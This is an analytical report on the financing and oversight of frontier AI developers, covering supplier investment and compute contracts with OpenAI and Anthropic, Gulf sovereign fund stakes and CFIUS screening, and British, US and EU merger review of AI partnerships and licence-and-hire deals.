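In September 2025, Nvidia announced a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems. In February 2026, Nvidia instead committed $30 billion in an ordinary funding round. Amazon, which had backed Anthropic since 2023, promised up to $50 billion in the same round.

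AMD, the weaker of the two chipmakers, had to offer OpenAI a potential ownership stake to win its business. When OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips, AMD gave it warrants to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for a cent each. OpenAI earns the warrants as it deploys the chips and AMD's share price rises. In spring 2026, James reported that OpenAI still expected the first gigawatt in the second half of the year.

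### What investors could do in 2024, and what has changed

The FTC's staff could compel companies to hand over private documents, so their report covers terms that the companies had left out of press releases. It describes the partnerships as of September 2024, and the staff take no position on whether any of them broke the law. The staff removed many names, so readers often can't tell which company held which right.

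The cloud companies obtained rights and information as well as shares. At least one could consult its partner's executives, and at least one received advance notice of important decisions. Another contract effectively stopped the developer from releasing a model on its own before the model reached the partner's cloud. Suppliers could also see developers' customer numbers and revenue, and at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs.

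At least two of the three partnerships also gave the supplier access to core technology, such as the models or the methods of training them. One partnership was with OpenAI and the other two were with Anthropic, so at least one of Anthropic's suppliers must have had such access. One cloud company called its partnership a "bridge" until its own model could compete, which means it was financing a developer while preparing to replace it.

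The sums have since grown. The FTC listed public commitments by Anthropic to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon and $3 billion with Google. By October 2026, Anthropic's contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft came to $269 billion, according to Rijo (2026), *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*. Microsoft's share of OpenAI's profits was reportedly capped at $92 billion in 2024, but its present stake has no cap.

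Exclusive arrangements have weakened, at least at OpenAI, which began using Microsoft as its only cloud provider in 2019. Suppliers now also lend and lease, and they guarantee other people's loans, which gives them a creditor's rights as well as a shareholder's.

### Whether suppliers have more power than regulators

Some observers think suppliers have more bargaining power than any regulator and use it only to negotiate commercial terms. The company's loss if an outsider refuses, L in the bargaining inequality, can be very large when that outsider supplies its computing.

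A three-month shortage of long-term computing capacity was enough to wipe out Anthropic's operating profit. The company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to a loss of $567 million in the third, on revenue of $17.0 billion. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the change to capacity that Anthropic bought at short notice.

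SpaceX is in the best position to exploit a developer's dependence on its suppliers. It rents Anthropic computing under two agreements worth about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is delivered, and it also owns a rival developer, xAI. Either side can end the agreements on 90 days' notice, starting in January 2027 for one and March for the other. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that Anthropic could lose the capacity before its replacements arrive. Unlike an attorney general, SpaceX would not have to persuade a judge before acting.

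However, p, the chance that a supplier would carry out such a threat, is lower than these numbers suggest. SpaceX would give up $3.1 billion a month by cancelling. Broadcom would endanger its largest expected customer, its own guarantees and its shares. Amazon would be threatening a company in which it has a claim worth $152.8 billion. A supplier can credibly threaten to raise a price or favour another customer, but most would lose too much by cutting a developer off.

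Developers can also play suppliers against each other because a cloud company, unlike the state of Delaware, has competitors they can turn to. According to an announcement published by GIC, the Singaporean state investor, Anthropic has new agreements with Amazon, with Google and Broadcom, and with SpaceX, and Claude is available on all three of the largest clouds.

Finding an alternative supplier takes time, because contracts can restrict a move and engineers have to adapt software to each kind of chip. Smaller suppliers also look fragile. Nick Patience, who follows the industry, reports that Anthropic may cancel a $34.9 billion contract with the cloud company Lambda, which missed a deadline. Another contract, worth up to $44.6 billion with Nscale, depends on financing that nobody has yet found. He therefore expects the largest cloud companies to have considerable say over Anthropic's costs.

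The largest suppliers are also not fully independent of one another, since Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia have each invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

The claim about power is about half right. Suppliers can apply pressure sooner and far more often than regulators, but a regulator's refusal can be final. OpenAI could not lawfully have avoided an order stopping its recapitalization, whereas people could form a rival to OpenAI without Microsoft's permission. The claim about what suppliers want has better support, because the terms made public so far overwhelmingly concern prices, volumes, technology and repayment.

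### How suppliers influence a company without voting

The companies defend non-voting shares by arguing that a supplier can own billions of dollars of stock without changing who controls the company. This is true of formal control. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that suppliers' Class N shares generally become voting shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer. Even this conversion would not threaten the founders' majority.

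A supplier can influence a developer without a vote on its board. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Microsoft, which had no seat on the board, offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. The offer was credible because Microsoft had the computing power and broad rights to OpenAI's technology. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in an interview quoted by the FTC that if OpenAI disappeared, "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data". The staff could therefore threaten to leave without abandoning their work, which greatly weakened the board's position.

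A supplier can also affect a developer's decisions without asking for anything. About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments falls due in the year after September 2026, or $5.9 billion a month, while its third-quarter revenue averaged $5.7 billion a month. If the directors chosen by Anthropic's trust delayed an important model for two months, sales might suffer but most of the computing bills would still be due. In the inequality, these contracts raise c, the cost of accepting any condition that slows the company down.

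Google's revenue targets create the same kind of pressure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic must reach $25 billion of revenue in a quarter to draw the last $10 billion of funding, and that delaying a release would leave it at $24 billion. The delay would cost $1 billion in sales and put the $10 billion at risk. Anthropic would face this pressure even if Google never voted on the release or mentioned it. Because the real targets are secret, outsiders cannot tell how close Anthropic is to such a choice.

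Anthropic's prospectus warns that some defaults under Broadcom's contracts could make a large part of the rent due at once and also limit Anthropic's use of the $42 billion loan to pay it. The prospectus acknowledges that Broadcom's several roles create "potential conflicts of interest" that could affect Anthropic's access to computing.

None of this proves that a supplier has changed a decision at Anthropic. Zinner points out that holding a contractual right is not evidence of using it as pressure. Since its listing, Anthropic has also had enough cash to survive a missed revenue target. OpenAI, which is using up cash quickly, would find that harder.

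### Whether any supplier has asked for safety

Microsoft's October 2025 agreement with OpenAI extends Microsoft's rights to models built after the arrival of AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails", but the published summary doesn't define those guardrails. The phrase seems to restrict what Microsoft may do with OpenAI's technology, so OpenAI may have asked for it. The agreement would also subject Microsoft's models to computing limits if Microsoft used that technology to build AGI before anyone had declared it. Those limits were far above the size of the systems then in use, and they protected OpenAI from a competitor at least as much as they protected the public.

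Under an earlier arrangement that went further, Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review their most capable models before release. Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in India before the board had reviewed it, which the company confirmed in 2024 after a former OpenAI employee described the episode to *The New York Times*.

The contracts are partly secret, so other safety terms may exist. But a supplier that had obtained one would have good reason to publicise it, and suppliers have a reason not to ask, because a condition that slows training or delays a release also reduces their sales. Competition among suppliers further weakens any such demand, because the developer could buy from one that didn't make it.

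One commercial term, Microsoft's research rights, may nevertheless limit concentrated power by accident, because it covered models that OpenAI built only for internal use. Executives who wanted to misuse a secret system would have had to worry that another company could see or copy it. Forethought recommends this sort of sharing among independent parties. However, the research rights were due to end once the panel verified AGI, when the danger would be greatest. Microsoft also has no duty to warn the public about what it sees.

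### What happens if the money runs out

Financial authorities have begun to treat these arrangements as a risk to the wider economy. Roach (2026) reports in *Meet Your Overlords* that Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, discussed the rapid growth of debt, circular financing and complex obligations behind AI infrastructure on 16 November 2026. Roach counts three major central banks that addressed such mechanisms that month.

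Circular financing makes a reversal more dangerous because suppliers take several losses at once. If a developer's revenue disappoints, its suppliers lose sales, the value of their shares in it falls, and lenders ask them to honour their guarantees. They then have less money to invest in the developer just when it needs more. Smaller cloud companies already face expensive credit. Patience reports that bonds from one of them, CoreWeave, yield around 15%, and that Nvidia has promised only "disciplined and selective" support for such companies.

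Hutcheson (2026) is less worried about the near term. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, uses Anthropic's expansion to argue that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing growth. Anthropic's cash supports this argument but is weaker evidence about OpenAI. Neither company's present finances show what would happen if investors stopped buying shares in all developers at once.

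A developer that needed to postpone its rent would have little bargaining power. The lenders who rescued MPower Financing took control of its board. A chip supplier that agreed to postpone billions of dollars in rent could ask for a great deal in return, including seats on the board, exclusive use of the computing or a permanent licence to the models.

OpenAI's agreements would slow such a rescue, because the Foundation could refuse to approve new voting shares and might have to warn California first. But most of the Foundation's wealth is its stake in the company, so it would have a strong reason to accept. An attorney general who objected would risk being blamed if the company collapsed, and the other negotiators would know it. L would be huge, but the chance that the attorney general would block the rescue might be close to zero.

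Anthropic's trust would face a similar choice without a state official to help it. Its directors could refuse to amend the charter and keep their powers, but the company might then no longer be able to pay for its computers.

Bankruptcy would be worse for either mission, because creditors come before shareholders. A judge can approve a sale of the company's main assets without the shareholder vote that Delaware law normally requires. Lawyers might dispute whether the OpenAI Foundation's veto over such a sale would survive bankruptcy. The buyer would get the models but keep its own board and charter. The most likely buyers would be companies with enough cash and computing power to run the models, such as the largest cloud companies. Unless competition authorities stopped it, such a sale could remove the protections at one developer and leave fewer companies controlling frontier AI.

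A rescuer who cared about concentrated power could also get more from a developer at that moment than at any other. The company would have little choice but to accept demands such as an independent monitor or real limits on executives' access to unreleased models. The rescuer would need its money and list of demands ready in advance, because a company that cannot pay next quarter's rent has only weeks to negotiate. Chip suppliers and their banks are the outsiders most likely to be ready.

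## Gulf sovereign money and the screening of foreign investment

Persian Gulf governments invest in AI developers through sovereign wealth funds, which manage a state's savings, and through companies those funds own. Chip suppliers finance developers mainly to sell more chips, but Gulf governments may want more than a profit, such as AI for their own security services or goodwill in Washington. However, they have mostly taken small stakes without special rights, and CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments, ordinarily has no power over such stakes.

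### Who has invested, and what they hold

Abu Dhabi, the capital of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), has invested most widely. Its sovereign fund Mubadala and its technology group G42 launched an AI investment company, MGX, in 2024. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) notes that MGX owns stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and that its chair, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser.

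The table draws on Semafor, Ya Libnan's *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026), Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*, and Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026), a critical history of the region's AI deals. The funds seldom publish their own share of a funding round, so the sums are for whole rounds, except those for Humain and Mubadala.

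| Investor | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | $6.6bn round, October 2024; co-led $122bn round, March 2026 | Co-led $30bn round, February 2026; $65bn round, May 2026; bought more at the listing | $20bn round, January 2026, and an earlier one |
| Mubadala (Abu Dhabi) | None known | Most of the $884m of shares sold by the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX in March 2024 | None known |
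| Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) | None known | $13bn round, September 2025; $65bn round, May 2026 | $20bn round, January 2026 |
| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | None known | None known | $3bn, before xAI merged with SpaceX |

Gulf money also went into SpaceX's listing in June 2026. 卜's *阿布扎比MGX募资500亿美元，加码AI基础设施投资* links to a report that the Saudi, Qatari and Kuwaiti funds were putting in billions of dollars.

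*From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that an MGX spokesperson put the firm's unrealised gain on Anthropic at about $20 billion when the shares closed at $97.17 on their first day. That price valued Anthropic at about $1.76 trillion, so MGX owned at least about 1.1% of it. Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) had reported that MGX was negotiating that February to invest hundreds of millions of dollars. At that round's valuation of $380 billion, even a $900 million investment would have gained only about $3 billion by November. MGX must therefore have made most of its gain on shares it bought earlier, or on much larger purchases.

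No Gulf fund appears to have a board seat at Anthropic, SpaceX or OpenAI. MGX can vote the shares it bought in Anthropic's listing, but its votes have little effect because the founders hold a majority. Outside shareholders have as little say at SpaceX and OpenAI. Any influence Gulf governments have over these companies must therefore come from something other than votes.

### How CFIUS reviews an investment

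CFIUS must establish jurisdiction before it can ask for anything. It can review any deal that could give a foreign investor control of a US business, and the law sets no minimum stake for control. In 2018, Congress also allowed it to review some smaller investments in businesses that handle critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. A frontier AI developer probably qualifies through its technology, its users' data or both.

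A smaller investment in such a business falls within CFIUS's powers only if the investor gains at least one of these rights:

- access to important technical information that is not public
- a seat on the board, an observer's place there, or the right to nominate someone to either
- a part in decisions about the sensitive technology or data, other than by voting shares

A passive stake usually falls outside CFIUS's authority because it carries none of these rights. A Gulf fund could buy 5% of Anthropic, worth about $75 billion at the listing price, and CFIUS ordinarily could not review the purchase as long as the fund only held and voted its shares.

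Even when CFIUS has jurisdiction, most investors can choose whether to notify it. An investor must file for some deals involving export-controlled technology. It must also file if a foreign government owns at least 49% of it and it is acquiring at least 25% of the votes in a sensitive business. Many investors file voluntarily because clearance protects them from a later order to sell. CFIUS also looks for unreported deals.

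The reviewers then weigh the threat from the investor, the weaknesses of the business and the harm that could follow. Suppose a fund with close ties to a Chinese company wants an observer's seat on an AI developer's board. The threat is the fund's ties, the weakness might be that observers receive research reports, and the harm would be a rival military learning how to build the developer's next model. If the seat is the only problem, CFIUS can clear the investment on condition that the fund gives it up.

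CFIUS writes such conditions into a mitigation agreement. The agreement can bar the investor from laboratories and technical files, require the company to store data in the United States, or reserve certain jobs for people the government has approved. It can also require outside audits and a security officer who reports to the government. A breach can bring heavy fines.

If no agreement would remove the risk, the president may prohibit the deal on credible evidence that the foreign investor might act to impair national security, and courts cannot review that finding.

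### Easier terms for favoured investors

In February 2025 President Trump issued the America First Investment Policy, a memorandum in which he promised closer scrutiny of Chinese investment and easier terms for allies. He welcomed passive investment from every country. He also told officials that mitigation agreements should generally consist of concrete steps a company can finish within a set time, rather than open-ended duties.

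This makes mitigation agreements less useful against the misuse of AI. A company can finish moving its data to American servers by a deadline, but it has to keep checking who uses its most capable models because it keeps training new ones. The policy states only a general preference, and the administration departed from it when it made a lasting say over US Steel a condition of approving the company's sale to a Japanese buyer. But a CFIUS official who wanted permanent monitoring at an AI developer would now have to justify an exception.

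The memorandum also promised a fast track for investors from allied and partner countries. The Treasury is building it through a "Known Investor Program", under which frequent investors would submit information about themselves before proposing a particular deal. Pillsbury's *Treasury Request CFIUS Known Investor Program* notes that the policy expressly includes sovereign wealth funds, if investors avoid partnering with America's adversaries. The Treasury asked for public comments in February 2026, and officials expect to start the programme in 2027 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says*).

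Hughes Hubbard's *CFIUS Seeks Public Input on Proposed Known Investor Program* summarises the proposed criteria, under which an investor would need a history of dealing with CFIUS, a clean compliance record and limited ties to adversary countries. MGX could have trouble showing that its ties are limited. Phenomenal World reports that when G42 gave up its Chinese holdings under US pressure, its shares in ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, went to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm linked to Sheikh Tahnoun. The transfer may not matter if the Treasury looks only at MGX, but if it looks at Sheikh Tahnoun, who chairs MGX, it will have to decide whether moving an asset between his companies counts as keeping a distance from China.

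The programme leaves CFIUS's legal powers unchanged, as Mondaq's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* points out, but it could still weaken the committee's bargaining position. An investor in a funding round that closes in three weeks will concede a lot to avoid a three-month review. A faster review reduces L, the loss from delay in the bargaining inequality. The government gets more information in exchange, which may help it choose better conditions but does not give the investor a reason to accept them.

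### Microsoft's agreement with G42

The best-known agreement on AI security in the Gulf came out of Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42, an Emirati company, in April 2024. Microsoft took a minority stake, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud. CFIUS had no role because it reviews foreign investment in American businesses. The US government could still influence the deal because G42 needed advanced American chips, which cannot go to the UAE without an export licence.

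The two companies made their commitments in what they called an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, negotiated in consultation with both governments. They said it bound them to high standards for the secure and responsible use of AI. The full text is not public, but its coverage includes physical and computer security, export controls and customer checks. G42 also agreed to remove Chinese equipment. Phenomenal World says secret talks with the US Commerce Department had already persuaded G42 to sell its shares in Chinese technology firms and take Huawei's chips out of its data centres.

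Commercially, the agreement has been a success. Microsoft said in November 2025 that its spending in the UAE would total $15.2 billion between 2023 and 2029, including its stake in G42. By then it had obtained export licences from the Biden and Trump administrations that together allowed it to ship chips with computing power equal to about 82,000 of Nvidia's older A100s. Microsoft attributed the licences to its security work.

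It is much harder to say whether G42 has kept its promises. Neither government has publicly accused it of a breach or published an audit. Removing Huawei's chips was a real achievement, because a data centre's equipment is expensive to swap back and inspectors can see it. The break with China was only partial, though. The ByteDance shares were one exception, and Phenomenal World notes that the UAE also continued to work with Chinese companies on 5G networks, drones and military technology.

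The agreement has one advantage over those that California and Delaware made with OpenAI, because G42 and Microsoft need a new licence whenever they want many more chips, and each generation of chips is soon out of date. L therefore does not fall to zero after the first shipment, whereas the states lost most of their bargaining power when OpenAI's recapitalization closed. An official who suspects a breach can hold up the next shipment without proving anything in court, as long as the administration wants to use that power.

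### Chips and promised investment

The Trump administration has used chip exports mainly to obtain investment. In May 2025 the president visited Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE, and his administration withdrew Biden-era rules that would have capped most countries' purchases of advanced chips. According to Phenomenal World, Saudi Arabia promised to invest up to $1 trillion in the United States and secured 18,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. The UAE was to receive up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year. It had already promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, and the White House said the UAE would also finance data centres there at least as large and powerful as those it built at home.

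The licences took another six months. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 of the advanced chips, nearly twice the number announced in May. It let G42 buy tens of thousands, far fewer than the yearly number announced for the UAE. G42's chips were for Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt computing centre it is developing with OpenAI, Nvidia and other companies. The department required buyers in both countries to meet security and reporting rules.

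The investment promises deserve caution. The UAE's pledge works out at $140 billion a year, about a quarter of the country's annual output. MGX, the fund most closely associated with AI, reportedly plans to invest up to $10 billion a year. The governments may be counting purchases, loans and projects they would have financed anyway. Since chips arrive in batches, Washington could withhold later licences until the money arrives. That would enforce the investment pledges, but the published terms include much less about how the Gulf's rulers may use the computing power.

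Money also reached the president's family. Shortly before the inauguration in January 2025, Phenomenal World reports, representatives of Sheikh Tahnoun paid $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company led by the Trump and Witkoff families. Two weeks before the May visit, it emerged that MGX would use the company's digital currency for a $2 billion investment. The White House has denied any conflict of interest, and the timing does not prove that the payments secured the chips. But it makes it less certain that American officials, including those at CFIUS, which answers to the president, are judging Gulf deals only by their effect on national security.

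### Amodei's message and its critics

According to Phenomenal World, Anthropic turned down Saudi money in 2024 on national security grounds, but Mubadala became a large shareholder that year by buying FTX's shares in the company. In July 2025, Dario Amodei told employees in a leaked message that Anthropic would now seek Gulf investment. *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) quotes his estimate that the Middle East had at least $100 billion to invest, and his view that staying at the frontier would be much harder without it. Anthropic's previous funding round had valued the whole company at $61.5 billion.

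Amodei conceded that the investment would enrich dictators, and wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle for running a business. He wanted purely financial investment that gave investors no leverage over the company. But he expected them to gain some "soft power" anyway, because Anthropic would hope for their money in later rounds and find it harder to refuse their requests. He also worried that the largest investments might come only with other concessions. He blamed a "race to the bottom" among developers, in which each gained by building closer ties with the region, and said that Anthropic could not stop it alone.

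His point about later rounds fits the bargaining inequality. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer wants to raise $40 billion and a Gulf fund offers $10 billion of it. Without the fund, the developer would have to cut its share price by 3% to attract enough other buyers, which would cost it about $1.2 billion. The fund then asks for a special version of the developer's model for the fund's government. The fund can decline to invest, so p is close to 1, and a developer that looks only at expected cost will agree if the request costs it less than about $1.2 billion. The fund doesn't need a contractual right to the special version, and it may not even need to ask for it aloud.

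Critics doubt that Anthropic can take Gulf money and keep its principles. The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026) contrasts the company's warnings about authoritarian AI with its acceptance of money from the UAE, a monarchy that bans political parties and punishes dissent. It describes reports linking Sheikh Tahnoun to the hacking of dissidents' phones and to a messaging app that monitored its users. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told The Intercept that the UAE's stake made Anthropic's case against authoritarian governments look more like a cynical policy position than a sincere belief.

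The Intercept also found internet records suggesting that staff at G42 and MGX can use Claude. This is weak evidence of influence through ownership, since companies with no stake in Anthropic use Claude too. The Intercept thinks the UAE's stake is probably small and its influence limited. The Intercept's strongest evidence is Amodei's admission about soft power, which he made before any of the rounds MGX is known to have joined.

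Anthropic's finances have since made that influence less likely. When it listed, $100 billion was less than 7% of its value, and investors wanted far more shares than it was selling. It could easily have replaced MGX in any 2026 funding round. OpenAI is more exposed because it still needs outside money to cover its losses. Phenomenal World cites reports that Altman has been seeking at least $50 billion from Gulf funds since early 2026. Stargate UAE would also put some of OpenAI's computing under a Gulf government's jurisdiction, which selling shares alone would not do.

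Defenders of Gulf investment say that the funds get profits but no control, which the voting arrangements at all three developers confirm. They add that Gulf states can turn to China. David Sacks, who was then advising the White House on AI, argued in 2025 that refusing to sell American chips would push the region towards Huawei. G42 removed Huawei's equipment, which supports the claim that American partners can beat Chinese rivals. But Gulf states can still work with both countries. Saudi Arabia's oil company, Aramco, uses models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and a subsidiary of the kingdom's sovereign fund has a $2 billion venture with Lenovo, a Chinese computer maker. Phenomenal World attributes the Gulf's choice of American AI partly to Nvidia's technical lead, but mostly to the region's long dependence on American power. Either reason would make it hard for the Gulf to switch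 fully to China, so Washington could probably have asked for more in return than it did.

### What screening can reach

CFIUS exists to stop foreigners from stealing secrets, disrupting supplies or gaining control of sensitive businesses. Some of these dangers overlap with those of concentrated power. If a foreign ruler obtained a seat on a developer's board and used it to get early access to an unreleased model, CFIUS could require him to give up the seat. But it has no power over most of the other ways a Gulf government might gain influence.

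| Source of influence | Who could stop it under US law |
|---|---|
| A board seat or access to unpublished research | CFIUS |
| A small stake without special rights | Ordinarily nobody |
| Hope of money in the next funding round | Nobody, unless it leads to a right that CFIUS covers |
| A contract to use a developer's models | Export officials, in limited cases |
| Data centres in the Gulf | The Commerce Department, through chip licences |

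CFIUS cannot act against an American executive who misuses a model if no foreign investor helped. A mitigation agreement might still protect against such an executive incidentally. If it required a developer to log every use of its unreleased models and send the records to an outside auditor, the auditor could notice misuse by anyone. CFIUS could impose that requirement only if a foreign investor had more than a passive stake, and it would have to write the requirement as protection against that investor. CFIUS also keeps its agreements confidential, so the public would not know that the safeguard existed or whether a later administration had dropped it.

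If the danger comes from the president, foreign investment review could make it worse. The president can block a deal or let it through, and no court can decide whether the security reasons were sound. An administration could approve a fund that had done business with the president's family and obstruct a developer that had refused a government request. The developer would struggle to prove this because the evidence would be secret.

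Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 reaches further, because it lets ministers review investors of any nationality, including British ones. Anyone who takes more than 25% of the shares or votes in a company working in certain parts of the AI industry must notify the government and wait for approval. Ministers can also examine a smaller stake if it gives the investor material influence over the company's policy. In 2022 they imposed security conditions on a British investment firm, Epiris, when it bought Sepura, which makes radios for the emergency services. A British founder who wanted to buy control of an AI developer could therefore face conditions that CFIUS has no power to impose on an American. But the Act does not cover small passive stakes, and it applies only to acquisitions, so a founder who already has control can keep it without approval. The decision is also made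 by a government minister, who may favour a founder friendly to the government.

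## Merger and competition review of AI deals

Unlike CFIUS, competition authorities can object to a merger whatever the buyer's nationality. They can also insist on a structural remedy, such as the sale of a division. But they can act only when one business acquires another or gains enough influence over it, and AI companies have found ways to combine money, technology and staff without meeting either condition.

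### When an authority can stop a deal

In the United States, companies must notify the FTC and the Justice Department of most large acquisitions and wait before closing. In 2026 this requirement starts at deals worth $133.9 million, according to the legal website Consilium Law, and above $535.5 million it applies regardless of the companies' size. If the agencies object, they have to convince a court that the merger may substantially lessen competition. Companies often settle first by agreeing to sell a business, and this remedy has worked best when they sold a complete one.

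The agencies judge the effect on competition partly from market shares. They square each company's percentage share and add up the results to get the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. When companies with shares a and b merge, the index rises by

(a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab

Under their 2023 guidelines, the US agencies presume a merger is unlawful if it raises the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (the sum of the squared market shares) by more than 100, to above 1,800. A hypothetical market of five AI developers with shares of 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% has an index of 2,250. A merger between the developers with 20% and 15% would raise it by 600 and trigger the presumption. If the largest developer instead bought a start-up with no customers yet, the index wouldn't change, because the start-up's market share is zero. The agencies could still argue that the start-up would have become a serious rival, but they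 couldn't rely on the presumption.

Many AI deals never reach merger review. The US notification requirement covers shares that carry a vote for directors, and suppliers such as Google and Nvidia hold Anthropic shares without that vote. The requirement also doesn't cover cloud contracts, which are sales of services, even when the customer can't do without them. The antitrust agencies may investigate deals that didn't have to be reported, but they usually start after closing, when delay no longer hurts the company.

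### Britain's ruling on Microsoft and OpenAI

British law reaches further because the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal that gives an investor "material influence" over a company's policy, which is much less than control. It can also review a later rise from material influence to control. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) applies this test to one of the industry's most important partnerships.

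The CMA opened its inquiry on 8 December 2023, three weeks after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, to find out whether Microsoft's part in his return meant that Microsoft now controlled OpenAI. It concluded from internal documents that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver". Microsoft had less than an hour's notice of the dismissal and hardly spoke to the board afterwards. Altman might not have got his job back without Microsoft's support, but OpenAI's executives and staff had also pressed for his return.

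The CMA also examined Microsoft's funding of OpenAI, its supply of computing power and its rights to OpenAI's technology. It found that Microsoft had used its position to push OpenAI's plans towards its own commercial aims. But OpenAI had found other investors and made deals that did not suit Microsoft, and in January 2025 Microsoft loosened its exclusive right to supply computing power. In March 2025 the CMA decided that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI but did not control it.

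That left the CMA with no power to review the partnership, and it never decided whether the partnership harmed competition. The CMA normally has four months to act after a deal closes or its main facts become known, and Microsoft acknowledged during the inquiry that it had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019. The CMA saw no reason to investigate then because OpenAI was selling nothing in Britain. In February 2023 Microsoft briefed the CMA on a new agreement, but the CMA again did not investigate because it thought Microsoft's influence had not changed. By the time OpenAI's importance was obvious, the CMA could have reviewed the partnership only if it had found that Microsoft had come to control OpenAI.

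The inquiry may have had some effect anyway. OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had no material influence over it. By September 2024, when it was planning its restructuring, OpenAI was giving the CMA examples of how Microsoft used its hold over critical inputs. A merger inquiry lets the weaker partner complain to the regulator. This inquiry also gave both companies a reason to loosen their ties before the decision, although the change of January 2025 can be explained by OpenAI's need for more computing than Microsoft was supplying.

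Politics may have made a tougher result less likely. That January, British ministers who wanted regulators to do more for economic growth replaced the CMA's chair with a former head of Amazon's UK business. Nothing in the published reasoning suggests that this affected the case, but companies will have noticed how easily ministers could replace the chair.

### Amazon and Google at Anthropic

The CMA found that it lacked jurisdiction over Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic, because Anthropic's UK turnover was no more than £70 million and the two companies together did not supply a quarter of any British market. Amazon had obtained the right to be consulted on significant business issues and to hear first about any possible change of control, so that it could make a counteroffer, according to the CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision*. The CMA thought that such consultation rights could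 contribute to material influence but did not have to decide whether they did. Amazon welcomed the CMA's acknowledgement that it lacked jurisdiction, ABC News reported in *Amazon's $4 billion partnership with AI startup Anthropic gets UK competition clearance*.

In November 2024 the CMA decided that Google's partnership with Anthropic did not qualify for merger review either (*Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry*). It did not believe that Google had gained material influence over Anthropic.

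Anthropic is now far too large for a new deal to escape review because of the company's size, but the time limit for reviewing its earlier deals has passed. A developer can be too small for review when an investor gains influence over it, and by the time it has grown large enough, the authority may have run out of time to act.

Parliament has partly closed this gap. Since January 2025 the CMA has been able to review a deal in which one company has at least a third of a British market and £350 million of UK turnover, even if the other sells very little in Britain. Amazon might well have met that test through its cloud business, but the deal would still have had to give Amazon material influence over the other company.

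### The European Commission's position

The European Commission can review a deal as a merger only if it brings a lasting change of control, which is a harder test to meet than Britain's. In June 2024 Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner, said Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI. She turned instead to the general rules against anticompetitive agreements and asked the companies about their exclusivity terms. Under those rules the Commission can forbid a contract term, but companies do not need its permission before investing.

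The Commission came closer to acting on Microsoft's deal with Inflection, a chatbot developer whose founders and most of its staff moved to Microsoft in March 2024. It regarded the deal as a merger, but one below its turnover thresholds, and seven EU countries asked it to take the case. That September, the EU's highest court ruled that countries cannot refer mergers they have no power to review themselves. The seven countries withdrew their requests, and the Commission dropped the case.

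### Hiring the staff without buying the company

In a licence-and-hire deal, a large company pays to license a start-up's technology and recruits the people who built it. Microsoft's payment to Inflection, for example, was formally a licensing fee. The start-up survives as a legal entity with its remaining staff, and it often keeps its investors' goodwill because they receive much of the money. *AI Acquihires Under Fire* (2026), a note by the law firm Mintz, explains that the buyer often avoids formal merger review this way.

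| Deal | Reported value | What the buyer obtained | Known response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | $650m | A licence, the founders and most of the staff | The CMA treated it as a merger and cleared it; the Commission dropped it |
| Meta and Scale AI, June 2025 | $15bn | A large minority stake and the chief executive | No public challenge |
| Nvidia and Groq, December 2025 | $20bn | A non-exclusive licence, the founder and other senior staff | Justice Department investigation |
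| Nvidia and Poolside, planned in August 2026 | $7bn | A licence, shares and over 100 staff | None known |

The first two values come from Reuters' *US FTC to scrutinize Big Tech's talent acquisition deals, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). The CMA's Inflection decision shows that merger law can cover talent acquisition deals. The CMA found that the team and its know-how amounted to a business, but cleared the deal because Inflection was not a strong competitor.

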